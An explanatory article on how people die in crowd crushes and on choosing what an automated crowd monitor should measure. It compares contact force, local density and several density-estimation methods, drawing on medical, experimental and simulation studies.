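# Choosing the right target quantity when automating crowd danger detection

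## How crowd crushes kill and what a monitor has to predict

A crowd crush happens when people are packed so tightly that the pressure of the bodies around them stops some of them from breathing, or topples them into a heap from which they cannot get up. Crowd accidents happen about once a month worldwide and killed more than 4,500 people between 2010 and 2019, according to *How crowd accidents are reported in the news media* (Feliciani, Corbetta and colleagues, 2023).

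An automated crowd monitor turns video or sensor data into a number, such as people per square metre, and raises an alarm when the number passes a limit. The best number to use depends on how people die in crushes and how early the events leading to their deaths become visible.

### "Stampede" and "crush"

Newspapers usually call these accidents stampedes. Feliciani and colleagues collected 372 press reports on 188 accidents and found "stampede" more common than "panic", with "crowd crush" gaining ground in recent years. Dictionaries define a stampede as a sudden rush, typically of frightened animals, so the word fits only accidents in which people run or flee. Some accidents do begin with a rush, as in Minsk in 1999, when people fleeing heavy rain rushed into a subway station (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014, *Saving Human Lives*), but people in a tightly packed crowd have no room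 to run.

In October 2026, 19 people died at a festival pavilion in Kolkata. A visitor quoted in IANS's *Eyewitnesses recount horror, say crowd mismanagement, sudden rain led to Kolkata stampede* (2026) said that nobody inside wanted to go out into the rain, while people at the entrance kept pushing in for shelter, until those inside fell on each other. The press still called it a stampede, and Stephen N R (2026), in *Kolkata stampede*, asked whether a warning of collapse had set off a panic. Investigators may yet find that it did, but Feliciani and colleagues report a consensus among researchers that panic is rare in crowd accidents and does not spread from person to person, and that people in them commonly help each other.

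*The causes and prevention of crowd disasters* (Fruin, 1993) explains why people at the back push forward. They have more room and cannot see the distress at the front. When the front ranks collapse, they feel the crowd move forward and follow. A monitor that looked for running or signs of fear could miss such an accident.

### Suffocation and collapse

A person has to expand the chest to breathe in. If a strong enough outside force prevents this, the person suffocates even with the mouth and nose clear. Doctors call this compressive asphyxia or traumatic asphyxia. The force also affects the circulation. *A Case of Obstructive Shock and Respiratory Failure*, a clinical report on a patient with a large bleed in the chest wall, explains that higher pressure inside the chest hinders blood from returning to the heart, so the heart pumps less out. *Traumatic asphyxia due to blunt chest trauma*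 (Sertaridou, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2012) describes how blood flows backwards into the veins of the head and neck and bursts small vessels there, causing the swollen, purple face typical of these cases. The details of the mechanism remain controversial.

The duration of compression matters as much as its force. Sertaridou and colleagues note that a person can briefly survive a heavy weight on the chest, while a fairly modest one may kill if it stays. They give two to five minutes as the typical duration of compression, and *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall* (Voucharas, Vouchara and colleagues, 2024) gives the same range for the onset of asphyxia. The crowd scientist Keith Still, quoted in PBS's *How and why do crowd surges turn deadly*, puts loss of consciousness at 30 seconds and asphyxia at around six minutes. These figures are rough because nobody can test them experimentally,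 but they all fall between 30 seconds and about six minutes.

The bodies of crush victims often show little damage beyond the signs of chest compression. Gill and Landi (2004) reviewed the deaths of nine people at a basketball game in New York in 1991. Most had the pinpoint haemorrhages that chest compression causes, and none had a fracture. Gill and Landi argue that such deaths are often wrongly blamed on blunt force. Fruin attributes virtually all crowd deaths to compressive asphyxia, rather than the "trampling" described in news reports. That may be slightly too strong. *Stampede or Crushing (Human)*, a hazard profile from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), also lists heart attacks, head injuries and direct crushing of organs as possible causes, though with little evidence for any of them. Evidence is thin in general because few victims undergo autopsy and authorities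 often withhold the reports, as Chang, Wang and colleagues (2024) complain in *A Crowd Disaster Study*, their editorial on the 2022 crush in Itaewon, Seoul.

Many victims die standing up. According to Chang and colleagues, they may fall to the ground only when the pressure eases. Until then, a dying person would look like everyone else on a camera above the crowd. Pressure from front to back is probably more dangerous than pressure from the sides, which spares the lungs and rib cage. Some survivors in Itaewon said they saved themselves by turning sideways.

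People also differ in the load they can bear, so a single force limit for everybody would be crude. The Itaewon dead were disproportionately women and people of small stature. An experiment on police restraint suggests that exhaustion and posture also matter. In *Thoracic weighting of restrained subjects during exhaustion recovery*, Campbell, Dakin and colleagues (2021) laid weights on the backs of volunteers lying face down and analysed the breathing of 17 of them. The weight alone cut the air they moved per minute by roughly 13 per cent. After hard exercise, those who held their hands behind the back or head steadily lost reserve air from their lungs while the weight lay on them, but those with their arms at their sides did not. The volunteers found this uncomfortable but tolerable, and they were not standing, so the percentages do not carry over to a crush. Still, the same load is probably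 harder to bear for someone who has struggled for half an hour with trapped arms.

The other route to death begins with a fall. In a packed crowd, people partly lean on their neighbours. When one person goes down, a hole opens, and the people around it are still pushed from behind but have nothing to hold them up in front. They step on the fallen person or fall as well, and the hole grows. Helbing and colleagues call this a "black hole effect"; others call it a crowd collapse. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) identifies it in videos of the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg where 21 people died in 2010. People at the bottom of such a pile mostly suffocate too, under the weight of the others, though some suffer fractures or injuries to the brain and internal organs from being trampled.

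Crushing and crowd collapse both usually end in suffocation, but their warning signs differ. Crushing takes a sustained load, whereas a single stumble, perhaps over a kerb or a lost shoe, is enough to start a collapse in a crowd that was bearable a moment before. *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd*, a simulation study, treats the two risks separately. Its crushing score depends on the average load on a person and how long it lasts, and its trampling risk depends on whether the person loses balance.

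### From arrivals to injuries

The chain of causes leading to a crush starts when more people enter a space than leave it. An alley of 200 square metres with 600 people in it holds three people per square metre. If 40 more people enter than leave every minute, it will hold seven per square metre after 20 minutes, even if everyone behaves well. A bottleneck makes the crowding worse because people who feel that they are making no progress move closer to those in front. The tighter packing slows the flow through the gap, which packs them tighter still.

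Then bodies begin to touch, and the mechanics change. Helbing and colleagues model people as circles seen from above. The force between two of them is zero until they touch, and from then on it is

f = k (r₁ + r₂ − d),

where r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the two bodies, d is the distance between their centres and k expresses how strongly bodies resist compression. Each person accelerates according to the sum of the pushes from all neighbours and walls, divided by the person's mass. Where a person wants to walk hardly matters any more. Small involuntary pushes pass from one body to the next and add up along lines of people, so that someone in the middle may feel a violent shove that nobody intended.

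In this model, a person's movement depends on the vector sum of the pushes on them, so movement can be a poor guide to danger. Equal pushes from the front and back cancel, so the person stays still, but the load on their chest can stop them from breathing. Unequal pushes move the person, and a large enough imbalance can make them fall. People who have fallen block the way for others, so fewer people get out and the density behind them rises again.

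Each quantity that a monitor might use belongs somewhere on this chain.

| Link in the chain | What happens | Candidate quantities |
|---|---|---|
| More people arrive than leave | Numbers grow; opposing or crossing streams slow the way out | Flow (people per metre of width per second); disorder of motion |
| Density rises | Gaps close; a one-way stream starts to halt and move in turns | Density (people per square metre); stop-and-go waves |
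| Bodies touch and forces add up | Pushes travel through the crowd | Contact force; its visible effects: velocity variance, crowd pressure, collective oscillation |
| Someone cannot breathe or falls | Injury and death | Load on the chest and its duration; number of people on the ground |

Stop-and-go waves are alternating phases of moving and halting that travel backwards through a dense one-way flow. Velocity variance measures how much people's speeds and directions differ from the local average. Crowd pressure is density multiplied by that variance. Despite its name, it measures motion, not force, and its units are 1/s². Collective oscillation is a slow orbital motion shared by hundreds of packed people. Disordered motion can also appear later in the chain of events as crowd turbulence, in which pushes from all sides throw people about.

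Contact force, the mechanical force in newtons that bodies, walls and barriers exert on a person, is the quantity closest to the harm, but it matters where it is measured. In simulations of a crowd with no way out, *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress* (2026) found that the load on the walls and the short-term load on individuals could not substitute for each other. A sensor on a barrier would not show how hard the crowd squeezes a person three metres away.

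### Three uses for one number

The target quantity is whatever designers build a monitor to estimate, predict or keep below a limit. A camera cannot measure the force on a person's chest, so the target is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the hazard because the two usually rise together. One proxy can also stand in for another. For example, Helbing and colleagues advise crowd managers who cannot measure density, itself a proxy for force, to watch how often people bump into each other.

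Lead time is the time between an alarm and the first serious injury. In Itaewon, according to *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster*, a caller warned the police of a possible crush at 18:34, another reported people falling and getting hurt at 20:09, and the first report of the fatal crush came at 22:15. An alarm early that evening would have left time to close streets, but only minutes would have remained if it had sounded after people's chests stopped moving.

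A false alarm is one that could have been ignored without anyone getting hurt, and a missed alarm is an injury that came without a warning. False alarms are hard to count in practice because if stewards clear an alley after an alarm and nobody gets hurt, they cannot know whether clearing it prevented injuries.

Operators may use a number to describe the present state of a crowd, for instance to decide where to send medics, or to predict danger. The number of people on the ground is excellent for description but nearly useless as a forecast because, as Helbing and colleagues warn, falls and cries for help come when the situation is already critical. A predictive number has to rise well before anyone is hurt, but what it measures doesn't have to cause the harm. For example, Helbing and colleagues treat people climbing walls and fences as a serious warning sign because they may be trying to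 escape.

The third use is control, where operators try to lower the number. This only works if the quantity causes the harm, or at least falls only when the cause does. The number of people climbing fences fails this test, because guards can bring it to zero by pulling people down, and the crush will continue with one fewer way out. The rate at which people enter is more useful for control, since staff can reduce it within a minute by closing a gate far from the crowd. But it is a poor measure of present danger, because a hall with clear exits can take a large stream of visitors. Density is a reasonable candidate for all three uses, and Helbing and colleagues call local density, measured around one point in the crowd, the most accurate indicator of danger.

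Most packed crowds go home unharmed, so even a good monitor of any of these quantities is likely to give many false alarms for each true one. Chatagnon, Tordeux and Chraibi (2025), in *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, reckon that only a small fraction of large events lead to accidents, and add that the triggers of many accidents in dense crowds remain unclear. Suppose that one packed evening in 1,000 turns dangerous, and a monitor raises the alarm on 99 per cent of dangerous evenings and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Over 1,000 evenings, it will give about 50 false alarms and one true one. These figures are invented, and dangerous evenings may well be rarer than one in 1,000.

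A higher limit reduces false alarms, but it solves the problem only if dangerous crowds reach values that harmless ones do not. Density may not meet this condition. Feliciani and colleagues associate more than 10 people per square metre with a high risk of casualties, but people have died in less dense crowds. To judge whether a quantity separates dangerous crowds from harmless ones, researchers need to measure it in packed crowds where nobody was hurt as well as in the few disasters recorded on camera.

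## Contact force, the quantity closest to the harm

Contact force is the easiest target quantity to justify, because compressive asphyxia comes from a load on the chest that lasts too long. Even a crowd that looks full is not suffocating anyone if nobody bears such a load. But researchers have measured contact forces almost entirely in laboratories, and the figures for how much force a body can survive are few and inconsistent.

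### How leaning and pushing add up

A standing person is roughly an upside-down pendulum, with most of the mass about a metre above the feet. Someone who tips forward has to take a step or rest on whatever is in front, and a packed crowd leaves no room for the step. Suppose that everyone in a line leans forward at an angle θ and touches the next person at shoulder height. If nobody is moving, the turning forces about each person's feet must balance, which gives

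F_front = F_behind + W (h_c / h_s) tan θ,

where F_behind is the push a person receives from behind, F_front is the push the person passes on, W is body weight, and h_c and h_s are the heights of the centre of mass and the shoulders. Each person passes on the whole push from behind and adds a share. For someone of 80 kg who leans ten degrees, with h_c at 1 metre and h_s at 1.4 metres, the share is about 100 newtons. Ten such people press on the eleventh with about 1,000 newtons, the weight of a 100 kg load. If the same ten people stood upright, they would exert no force at all, and the density would be practically the same.

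Real people also brace, twist and shove, so the measured forces vary widely. In guardrail tests that Fruin cites, people leaning and pushing exerted forces of 30 to 75 per cent of their body weight. In an American test, three people produced 792 newtons by leaning and 609 by pushing. In an Australian one, three people produced 1,370 newtons by doing both. Five people in a simulated panic reached 3,430 newtons, or nearly 700 each.

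A wall adds to the load because people against it can't absorb a push by stepping forward, so they take force from both sides. People at the front may also push back against the crowd to get room to breathe. Fruin suspects this happened outside a concert in Cincinnati in 1979, where the bodies lay in a line about nine metres from the wall. People at the back had probably pressed forward while those at the front pushed off the wall, and the two forces met in between.

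At the extreme, bodies lock together and nobody can move, a state Chatagnon and colleagues call wedging. They know of no published work that measures when it begins. Simulations are of limited help because most represent people as flat discs, which cannot lean. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) proposes a model with separate legs and upper bodies, and criticises current models for largely neglecting how people keep their balance under contact.

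### How much load a person can survive

Most of the figures come from two works. The first is a 1993 conference paper on crowd pressure monitoring by Hopkins and colleagues, which Keith Still quotes on his web page *Pressure modelling/analysis*. The second is *Acute forces required for fatal compression asphyxia* by Kroll, Still and colleagues (2017), which uses a model of the rib cage to estimate the force that causes flail chest, an injury in which so many ribs break that the chest wall can no longer draw in air.

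| Load | Duration | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 623 N; 800 N if allowed to push back | Not stated | Limit of what men would tolerate against a bar 10 cm wide | Volunteers' discomfort or anxiety; Hopkins, quoted by Still |
| Up to 1,000 N | Not stated | No broken ribs or clinically significant effect on breathing | Volunteers lying face down; earlier research cited by Kroll and colleagues |
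| 1,112 N | 4–6 minutes | Death | Estimate for one case; Hopkins, quoted by Still |
| 6,227 N | 15 seconds | Death | Estimate for one case; Hopkins, quoted by Still |
| 2,550 ± 250 N, steady | Under 4 minutes | Flail chest | Model of an adult man; Kroll and colleagues |
| 4,050 ± 320 N, sudden | Brief | Flail chest | Model of an adult man; Kroll and colleagues |

The rib-cage figures are the most precise but the least relevant to crowds. The nine victims whom Gill and Landi reviewed had no fractures, so the loads that killed them were presumably too small to break ribs. Kroll and colleagues say their model does not cover moderate compression lasting four minutes or more, as in a crowd crush, where people generally die from a prolonged lack of oxygen. They did not model women, and their results do not apply to people with brittle bones. Three of the five researchers have served as experts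 in law-enforcement litigation, where the force needed to suffocate someone is disputed.

The estimate of 1,112 newtons for four to six minutes fits a crowd death better, but it conflicts with some of the evidence that Kroll and colleagues collected. English courts once laid weights on prisoners who refused to plead, and officers recorded the results. William Spiggot bore 350 pounds, or about 1,560 newtons, for half an hour, and agreed to plead after another 50 pounds were added. He said afterwards that he could breathe only with the lower part of his stomach. This may explain why he survived, since he lay on his back with the weight on his chest and his diaphragm could still push his belly out. In a crowd, bodies press on the belly as well.

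Motomura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2019) loaded the chest and abdomen separately in 14 healthy young women, putting 0, 10 or 20 kg on each in eight combinations. The heaviest combination came to only about 390 newtons, because researchers cannot ethically take volunteers to the point of respiratory failure. Any lethal limit from such an experiment is therefore an extrapolation.

A monitor of contact force would need to track both load and time. *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd* combines them in a formula for crushing risk, taken from earlier experiments:

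R = A [ln(f + U)]^η × [ln(D + V)]^μ − B f − W.

Here f is the average load on a person, D is how long it lasts, and the other letters are fitted constants (W no longer stands for weight). Because the formula multiplies load and duration, a long, moderate squeeze can score as high as a short, hard one. This agrees with the medical evidence, but the formula cannot be more reliable than the limited data on human tolerance behind it. Chatagnon and colleagues complain that crowd researchers underuse even the data that exist.

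### A push through a row of five people

*Forward propagation of a push through a row of people* (Feldmann and Adrian, 2023) describes a small experiment at the Jülich research centre in Germany that provides the clearest measurements of how force travels. In April 2021, five people at a time stood in a row on martial-arts mats, and an experimenter swung a horizontally hung punching bag into the back of the last one. The row stood either close to a wall or with free space in front. The people stood touching each other, at elbow distance or at arm's length, and held their arms up, down or however they liked.

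A pad on the punching bag, with 2,500 pressure cells, recorded the push 34 times a second, and a larger pad on the wall recorded the push that reached it. Overhead cameras tracked the participants' hats, and suits, each with 17 motion sensors, recorded how the participants' limbs moved. Adding up the pressure over the pad gives the force, and adding up the force over time gives the impulse, in newton-seconds (N·s). Feldmann and Adrian used the impulse as the strength of a push.

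When the participants stood touching, every push moved all five. At elbow distance a push had to exceed 75 N·s to do so, and at arm's length 90 N·s. Without a wall, stronger pushes travelled further, up to about three metres, by which point they had passed through the whole row. The speed of a push, in metres per second, rose with its impulse J:

v = 0.012 J + 1.13 with arms down,

v = 0.012 J + 1.93 with arms up.

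A push of 100 N·s travelled at about 2.3 metres per second with arms down. It travelled faster with arms up, at about 3.1 metres per second, probably because people with raised arms were already touching the person in front. At those speeds a push crosses three metres in about a second, so a monitor that averages its readings over ten seconds could easily miss it.

The distance between people, and therefore the density along the row, had no effect on the speed. Feldmann and Adrian hesitate to extend this finding to a crowd with people on all sides. Participants rated elbow distance, not the tightest spacing, as the most dangerous, and the wall pad recorded its highest impulses at that distance. Feldmann and Adrian suspect that people at elbow distance had room to pick up speed but not to step and recover. A monitor based on density would have ranked the touching row as the most dangerous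 of the three. That might have been right for a sustained squeeze, but these were single shoves, which mainly threaten balance.

The experiment was small, with 97 pushes on eight people, who knew a push was coming. The experimenter may have pushed more gently when there was a wall. The impulses were much larger at the wall than at the bag, but this does not show that the row amplified the push, because the two pads differed in sensitivity and people stayed pressed against the wall for up to several seconds. Pushes that people perceived as equally strong varied greatly in measured impulse, which is a reason to be cautious about survivors' estimates of force.

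### Pressure sensors in a larger crowd

Six months later, researchers from Jülich and several universities tried to measure forces in a larger group. *Pedestrian Crowd Management Experiments* (Boomers, Boltes and colleagues, 2023) describes four days of tests with about 1,000 participants in a Düsseldorf event hall. On the last day, groups of up to 200 people took part in experiments at a bottleneck with a pressure pad on the wall at each side. Each pad measured about 58 by 88 centimetres, started 97 centimetres above the floor and wrapped around the corner, with 10 centimetres inside the opening and the rest facing the crowd. The researchers calibrated the pads with weights of up to 120 kg and covered them with Teflon foil to reduce sideways drag.

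Such pads can show how force at an exit changes as people pass or get stuck. *Pressure dynamics in the bottleneck flow of self-propelled particles* (2025) uses a similar setup with small self-propelled devices instead of people, and compares the forces on the exit walls during clogs and bursts of outflow. In both cases, the sensors measure only the force that reaches the edge of the opening.

To measure the load on people inside the crowd, Boomers and colleagues gave two participants T-shirts with pockets for pressure pads on the back and both upper arms. A tablet in the chest pocket was meant to save the readings 25 times a second. The shirts recorded no pressure data, and Boomers and colleagues do not say why.

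Even with working electronics, the shirts would have missed much of what matters for safety. They had no chest pad. The two wearers, 1.91 and 2.04 metres tall, were chosen so that as much pressure as possible would fall on the central part of the back, but small people seem to be at greater risk in a crush. The pads also had a lower limit of 0.14 newtons per square centimetre, so they would not have registered a load spread evenly over the back pad until it reached about 90 newtons.

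### Wall pressure and the load on one person

Walls are easier to instrument than people, but a simulation suggests that a low load on a venue's walls may not mean a low load on its visitors. *Macroscopic wall pressure and microscopic contact load in crowds without egress*, which Shen and Chen completed in July 2026, simulates 400 people in a closed square hall for about 11 minutes. It measures both wall pressure, which is the time-averaged momentum that people transfer to the walls per second and per metre of wall, and the largest impulse that any one person receives in a single collision.

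The simulated people bounce off each other, repel their neighbours and try to move towards one side of the hall, as if to a stage. Shen and Chen varied how strongly people turned back towards their own group after a collision and how strongly those near a wall turned away from it. Both behaviours lowered the wall pressure by keeping people in the middle of the hall, but they also concentrated movement and collisions there, so low wall pressure often came with a high peak impulse. Pushing and sliding between people had the opposite effect, driving them towards the walls. With all these behaviours switched on, Shen and Chen had difficulty finding a setting that minimised both measures.

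Suppose stewards in a locked-down concert hall persuade people to keep away from the walls and stay with their friends. In the model, someone in the middle may then receive a harder blow than before, even as the wall sensor readings fall and the control room concludes that the crowd is safer.

The model is too far from a real crush to show how often this would happen. Its hall, 31.25 metres on each side, holds only about 0.4 people per square metre, and their bodies cover 8 per cent of the floor. The simulated people are rigid discs that cannot lean, fall or stay squeezed. The highest impulses, from about 650 to 880 N·s depending on group size, are also hard to believe. An impulse of 650 N·s would change a 60 kg person's velocity by nearly 11 metres per second, about a sprinter's top speed. It is also more than seven times the push that moved the whole Jülich row at arm's length.

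Shen and Chen convert these impulses into forces of several hundred to about 1,000 newtons by assuming that each contact lasts one second, and note that these forces match wall loads reported from disasters. If each contact lasted a tenth of a second, the forces would be ten times higher and would no longer match those loads. They did not test the model against measurements from a real crowd. The trade-off also depends on which behaviours are combined, since it did not generally appear when people only collided and turned. The simulation shows that a wall average and an individual peak can move in opposite directions, but it provides little evidence of how large either would be in a packed hall.

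### Why overhead video cannot show force

Software can calculate velocities and accelerations from the positions recorded by a camera above a crowd, but it cannot calculate the contact forces on a person from that motion. Opposing pushes cancel, so those from the front and the back can both grow by 800 newtons without changing how the person moves. Better cameras cannot solve this problem, because even a perfect record of the motion would not reveal these forces.

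Software could try to estimate the force from how far bodies are squashed together, as in the contact formula of Helbing and colleagues. The squashing amounts to a few centimetres at most, and overhead cameras mainly record heads. In the Jülich experiment, with five people in coded hats, Feldmann and Adrian estimated that calibration introduced an error of 1.2 to 1.5 centimetres in head position and that locating the top of the head added about 3 more. Heads also move independently of chests. *Crowds in front of bottlenecks at entrances* (Adrian, Seyfried and Sieben, 2020) describes an earlier experiment at a mock concert entrance where several people leaned their heads over the barriers, and the researchers had to move their recorded positions back inside before calculating density.

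A less direct approach looks for a pattern of movement that tends to accompany high force. *Mutual Information for the Detection of Crush* tests mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In simulated evacuations, it fell as force rose. But a simulation's programmed rules produce both the forces and the movements, so the correlation may only reflect those rules. To confirm it, researchers would need force readings from inside a real crowd. Crowd pressure has the same weakness, since its formula contains only density and motion.

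### Barriers, wearables and pushing detectors

Instrumented barriers are the most practical substitute because they stay in place, have a power supply and measure actual force. At a stage front, where the crowd presses against the barrier, a rising load is direct evidence of pressure on the people there. A low reading is much weaker evidence of safety. In Cincinnati the victims lay nine metres from the wall. A sensor on the wall might have registered the front ranks pushing off it, but could not have shown where the forces met. A load cell under a long barrier also gives the same 2,000-newton reading whether the force comes from ten people or two.

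Wearable sensors measure at the right place, but only on the people who wear them. Still's page describes tests at the Roskilde festival in Denmark in 2011 with six suits that transmitted pressure and temperature, alongside sensors on the barriers. The tests were meant to calibrate a model of surges, and wearables suit that purpose well. If six suits were used as an alarm in a crowd of 5,000, they would cover about one person in 800, so a person in trouble would almost certainly not be wearing one.

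Detecting pushing from video requires no special equipment in the crowd, but this research treats pushing as something people do to get ahead, not as force. Feldmann and Adrian say that existing rating methods count closing gaps and overtaking as pushing, and cite a deep-learning detector by Alia and colleagues in connection with this. They also note that people in dense crowds push each other unintentionally because they have no space. Once a crowd is wedged, nobody can overtake and there are no gaps left to close, so a detector of this kind could report less pushing just when the load on people's chests is highest.

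Pushing detectors may be more useful earlier in the evening. Adrian and colleagues asked groups of students to imagine that they were entering a concert, first with a good view only for those who got in early, and then with a good view for everyone. In most pairs of runs, the density near the entrance was three to four people per square metre higher in the first case, and it usually peaked within seconds of the start. A camera system that detected overtaking and closing gaps could warn staff that a queue was about to become this kind of crush, while they could still slow the arrivals. Many harmless entrance queues would also set it off, since students in these experiments said that pushing was unfair but a way to get in faster.

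## Density and how it is measured

Density is much easier to measure than contact force. It takes only a head count and a floor area, so a steward with a site plan can estimate it and notice when a computer's figure is absurd. A crowd researcher interviewed in KQED's *8 tips to follow if you're trapped in a crushing crowd* calls it "the critical variable" and the first thing researchers measure.

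Density rises early, before people are packed tightly enough for pushes to pass from one body to the next. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007) analysed video of pilgrims near Mecca and found that the flow fell to a third or less once the local density exceeded six people per square metre. Fewer people then left than arrived. An alarm set well below six people per square metre can sound before the flow drops.

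Organisers can also plan for density by admitting, for example, 2,000 people to a 500-square-metre yard if they allow four people per square metre. During the event, staff can lower the density by holding people back, which Fruin (1984), in *Crowd dynamics and auditorium management*, calls metering. At Madison Square Garden in New York, attendants limited the number of people entering the escalator landings after a performance. The designers of a footbridge between the Oakland stadium and its railway station matched its capacity to that of the trains. Metering creates a waiting crowd, so Fruin advises keeping the queue away from the bottleneck so that staff can control it better.

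### Where the usual limits come from

Many limits go back to the levels of service scale, which runs from A, with plenty of space, to F, with the least. The thesis *Designing for Pedestrians. A Level of Service Concept* (Fruin, 1970) sets separate standards for queues, walkways and stairs. The evidence concerned ease of movement. In a paper of the same title, Fruin describes using time-lapse photography to relate pedestrians' flow and convenience to how closely they were packed.

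The pedestrian levels in the American *Highway Capacity Manual* derive mainly from this research, according to the New York City planning department's *Pedestrian Level of Service Study, Phase I* (2006). In the manual's table from 2000, reproduced in the university handout *Pedestrian LOS*, a walkway is at level F when each person has less than 8 square feet, which means more than about 1.35 people per square metre. A queue reaches level F only at 2 square feet or less per person, or about 5.4 people per square metre, which is four times the walkway threshold.

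In the 1984 article, Fruin gave separate figures for danger. People start to touch involuntarily at about 3 square feet each (3.6 people per square metre), and dangerous forces may develop below 2 square feet. At 1.5 square feet, or about seven people per square metre, people lose control of their movement and shock waves pass through the crowd. Fruin repeated the figure of seven in 1993, describing such a crowd as "almost a fluid mass". The figure comes from the floor area that a body covers and from experience of past accidents, not from density measurements during a crush.

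Keith Still argues in *Crowd dynamics*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis from 2000, that Fruin's observations of street pedestrians are a poor guide to stadium crowds. Outside the old Wembley Stadium in London, Still observed four to six people per square metre before a cup final, in an area with no recorded injury from congestion. The British guide to safety at sports grounds, known as the Green Guide, allowed 40 people per ten square metres in moving crowds and 47 in standing areas. The crowd at one set of Wembley turnstiles regularly exceeded the lower figure. Still proposed an alert in crowd simulations when anyone spent more than six minutes above four people per square metre. Six minutes was the time the turnstiles needed to admit the 500 people in front of them. That crowd came to no harm, so the threshold does not show that a longer wait would have been dangerous.

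In *Static and Dynamic Crowd Densities at Major Public Events*, a report for the German Fire Protection Association, Oberhagemann (2012) argues on physical grounds for a limit of about six people per square metre. At five, someone who is pushed can still take a step or lean into the push, but at six, other people's legs are in the way. Oberhagemann calculates that only 88 newtons at shoulder height would tip over a rigid figure weighing 75 kg, which would then push the next one. In photographs of events, people who packed themselves together voluntarily reached at most five to six per square metre, which fits this argument. At a station during the Love Parade in Dortmund, pressure from other people forced the density up to 6.2.

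| People per m² | What the figure marks | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 on walkways, 5.4 in queues | Level of service F | Mainly Fruin's studies of ordinary pedestrians |
| 2 | German limit for assembly buildings | Chosen to be harmless, according to Oberhagemann |
| 4 moving, 4.7 standing | Green Guide limits | Official guidance; Wembley crowds exceeded 4 without recorded injury |
| About 6 | No room left to absorb a push | Body geometry and pictures of events |
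| About 7 | Crowd moves almost like a fluid | Body size and past accidents |
| 8 | Standing room on German buses | Traffic law; Oberhagemann finds no scientific justification |

None of these limits rests on a comparison between the densities at which people died and the densities at which nobody was hurt.

### Three ways to calculate local density

The simplest method is a grid. Software divides the floor into square cells of width w and counts the n people in each cell:

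ρ = n / w².

The Voronoi method gives each person the patch of floor that is closer to them than to anyone else. If person i's patch has area A_i, the density there is

ρ_i = 1 / A_i.

The Gaussian method spreads each person over the floor as a smooth hump and adds up the humps. At a point r, the density is

ρ(r) = (1 / πR²) Σ_j exp(−|r_j − r|² / R²),

where r_j is the position of person j and R sets the width of the hump. Johansson, Helbing and colleagues (2008), in *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety*, calculate that 63 per cent of a person's weight falls within a distance R. A larger R averages over more floor and flattens the peaks.

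The methods can give very different densities for the same crowd, for example when 16 people stand in a four-by-four block, with their heads 40 cm apart, in the middle of an otherwise empty yard of 100 square metres.

| Method | People per m² |
|---|---|
| Average over the yard | 0.16 |
| Grid with 1 m cells, highest cell | 4 or 9, depending on where the lines fall |
| Gaussian, R = 1 m, centre of the block | 3.5 |
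| Gaussian, R = 0.7 m, centre of the block | 5.1 |
| Voronoi, the four people in the middle | 6.25 |

A grid cell centred on the block contains four people, but moving the grid 20 cm sideways and 20 cm forwards puts nine people in one cell. With the Gaussian method, whether an alarm set at five people per square metre sounds depends on whether R is 1 metre or 0.7 metres.

Hillebrand, Hoogeveen and Geraerts (2018), in *Comparing Different Metrics Quantifying Pedestrian Safety*, compared six ways of calculating density. They simulated people walking round a U-turn, round a corner and through a T-junction, with 0.5 to 2.5 new people per second, and recorded every position ten times a second for ten minutes. They then sorted the densities from each method into levels based on Fruin's. Nearly all the methods gave significantly different results at nearly every rate of entry. Whether a scene counted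 as safe depended on the method, so they conclude that no single cut-off works for all the methods and call for a standard.

Walls caused some of the disagreement. An ordinary Gaussian hump extends through a wall, so a person adds to the density on the other side even though nobody there can feel them push. Hillebrand and colleagues instead measured distance along the route a person would have to walk. This version gave consistently higher densities than the other Gaussian ones, and they recommend it because they prefer to err on the side of caution. But the simulation includes no injuries, so it can't show that the higher figure predicts danger better, and higher readings mean more false alarms. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since they used an R of 0.7 metres for their own version and 1 metre for the one from Helbing's group. Their top danger level starts at 2.17 people per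 square metre, far below the density of a crush.

In the Voronoi method, the patch of a person at the edge of a group may extend forever because no neighbour closes it off, and the density there then drops to zero. A common remedy is to cap each patch at two square metres, but then no patch can have a density below 0.5 people per square metre. In Hillebrand and colleagues' simulations, this cap made nearly empty scenes look equally crowded everywhere.

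Mullick, Appert-Rolland and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Bias in Pedestrian Density Estimation*, propose a better remedy. They cut off each patch at the outline of the group and correct for the missing part:

ρ_i = (α_i / 2π) × (1 / A_i).

Here A_i is the area that remains and α_i is the angle, in radians, that it fills around the person. In the block of 16, this gives 6.25 people per square metre for everyone, including those at the corners.

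Mullick and colleagues also found a bias in the grid and Gaussian methods when software follows one person. A small cell around that person is never empty, so a cell 50 cm wide gives a density of at least four people per square metre even if nobody else is nearby. If the software doesn't count that person, the measured density may be zero even when neighbours stand just outside the cell. The Voronoi method avoids both errors because the patch always depends on the nearest neighbours.

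They tested the methods on 36 to 38 volunteers who walked across a hall in two groups. In a packed crowd, walls and barriers would close off many of the edge patches, so the correction would probably matter less. They also warn that, in crowds of any size, density is well defined only over an area large compared with one person but small compared with the distance over which the crowding changes, and crowds rarely contain such an area. Designers of a monitor therefore have to decide over what area crowding becomes dangerous.

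### The average hides the peak

If 1,400 people stand in 280 square metres, the average density is five people per square metre. Johansson and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the highest local densities are about twice the average, which suggests that parts of this crowd are at about ten per square metre. For this reason, they advise keeping the average below four.

The factor-of-two rule comes from crowds of pilgrims who were smaller on average than Europeans or Americans, and it cannot hold everywhere. Oberhagemann estimates that clothed Central Europeans fit at most about 6.6 to a square metre. A crowd of them averaging five per square metre could not reach a local density of ten, but it would already be close to its physical limit. The rule is a good reason to measure density locally, since estimating the peak by doubling the average is unreliable.

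People do not spread out evenly in a space. *Crowd problems and crowd safety*, another chapter of Still's thesis, criticises the belief that a crowd "finds its own level" as water does. At one Wembley gate, the turnstile nearest the approach admitted twice as many people on average as the one at the far end. In front of a stage or in a filling pen, people compete for space and have little room to move to an emptier part. The average density over the whole pen can look acceptable while the front is dangerously full.

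### Counting arrivals and departures

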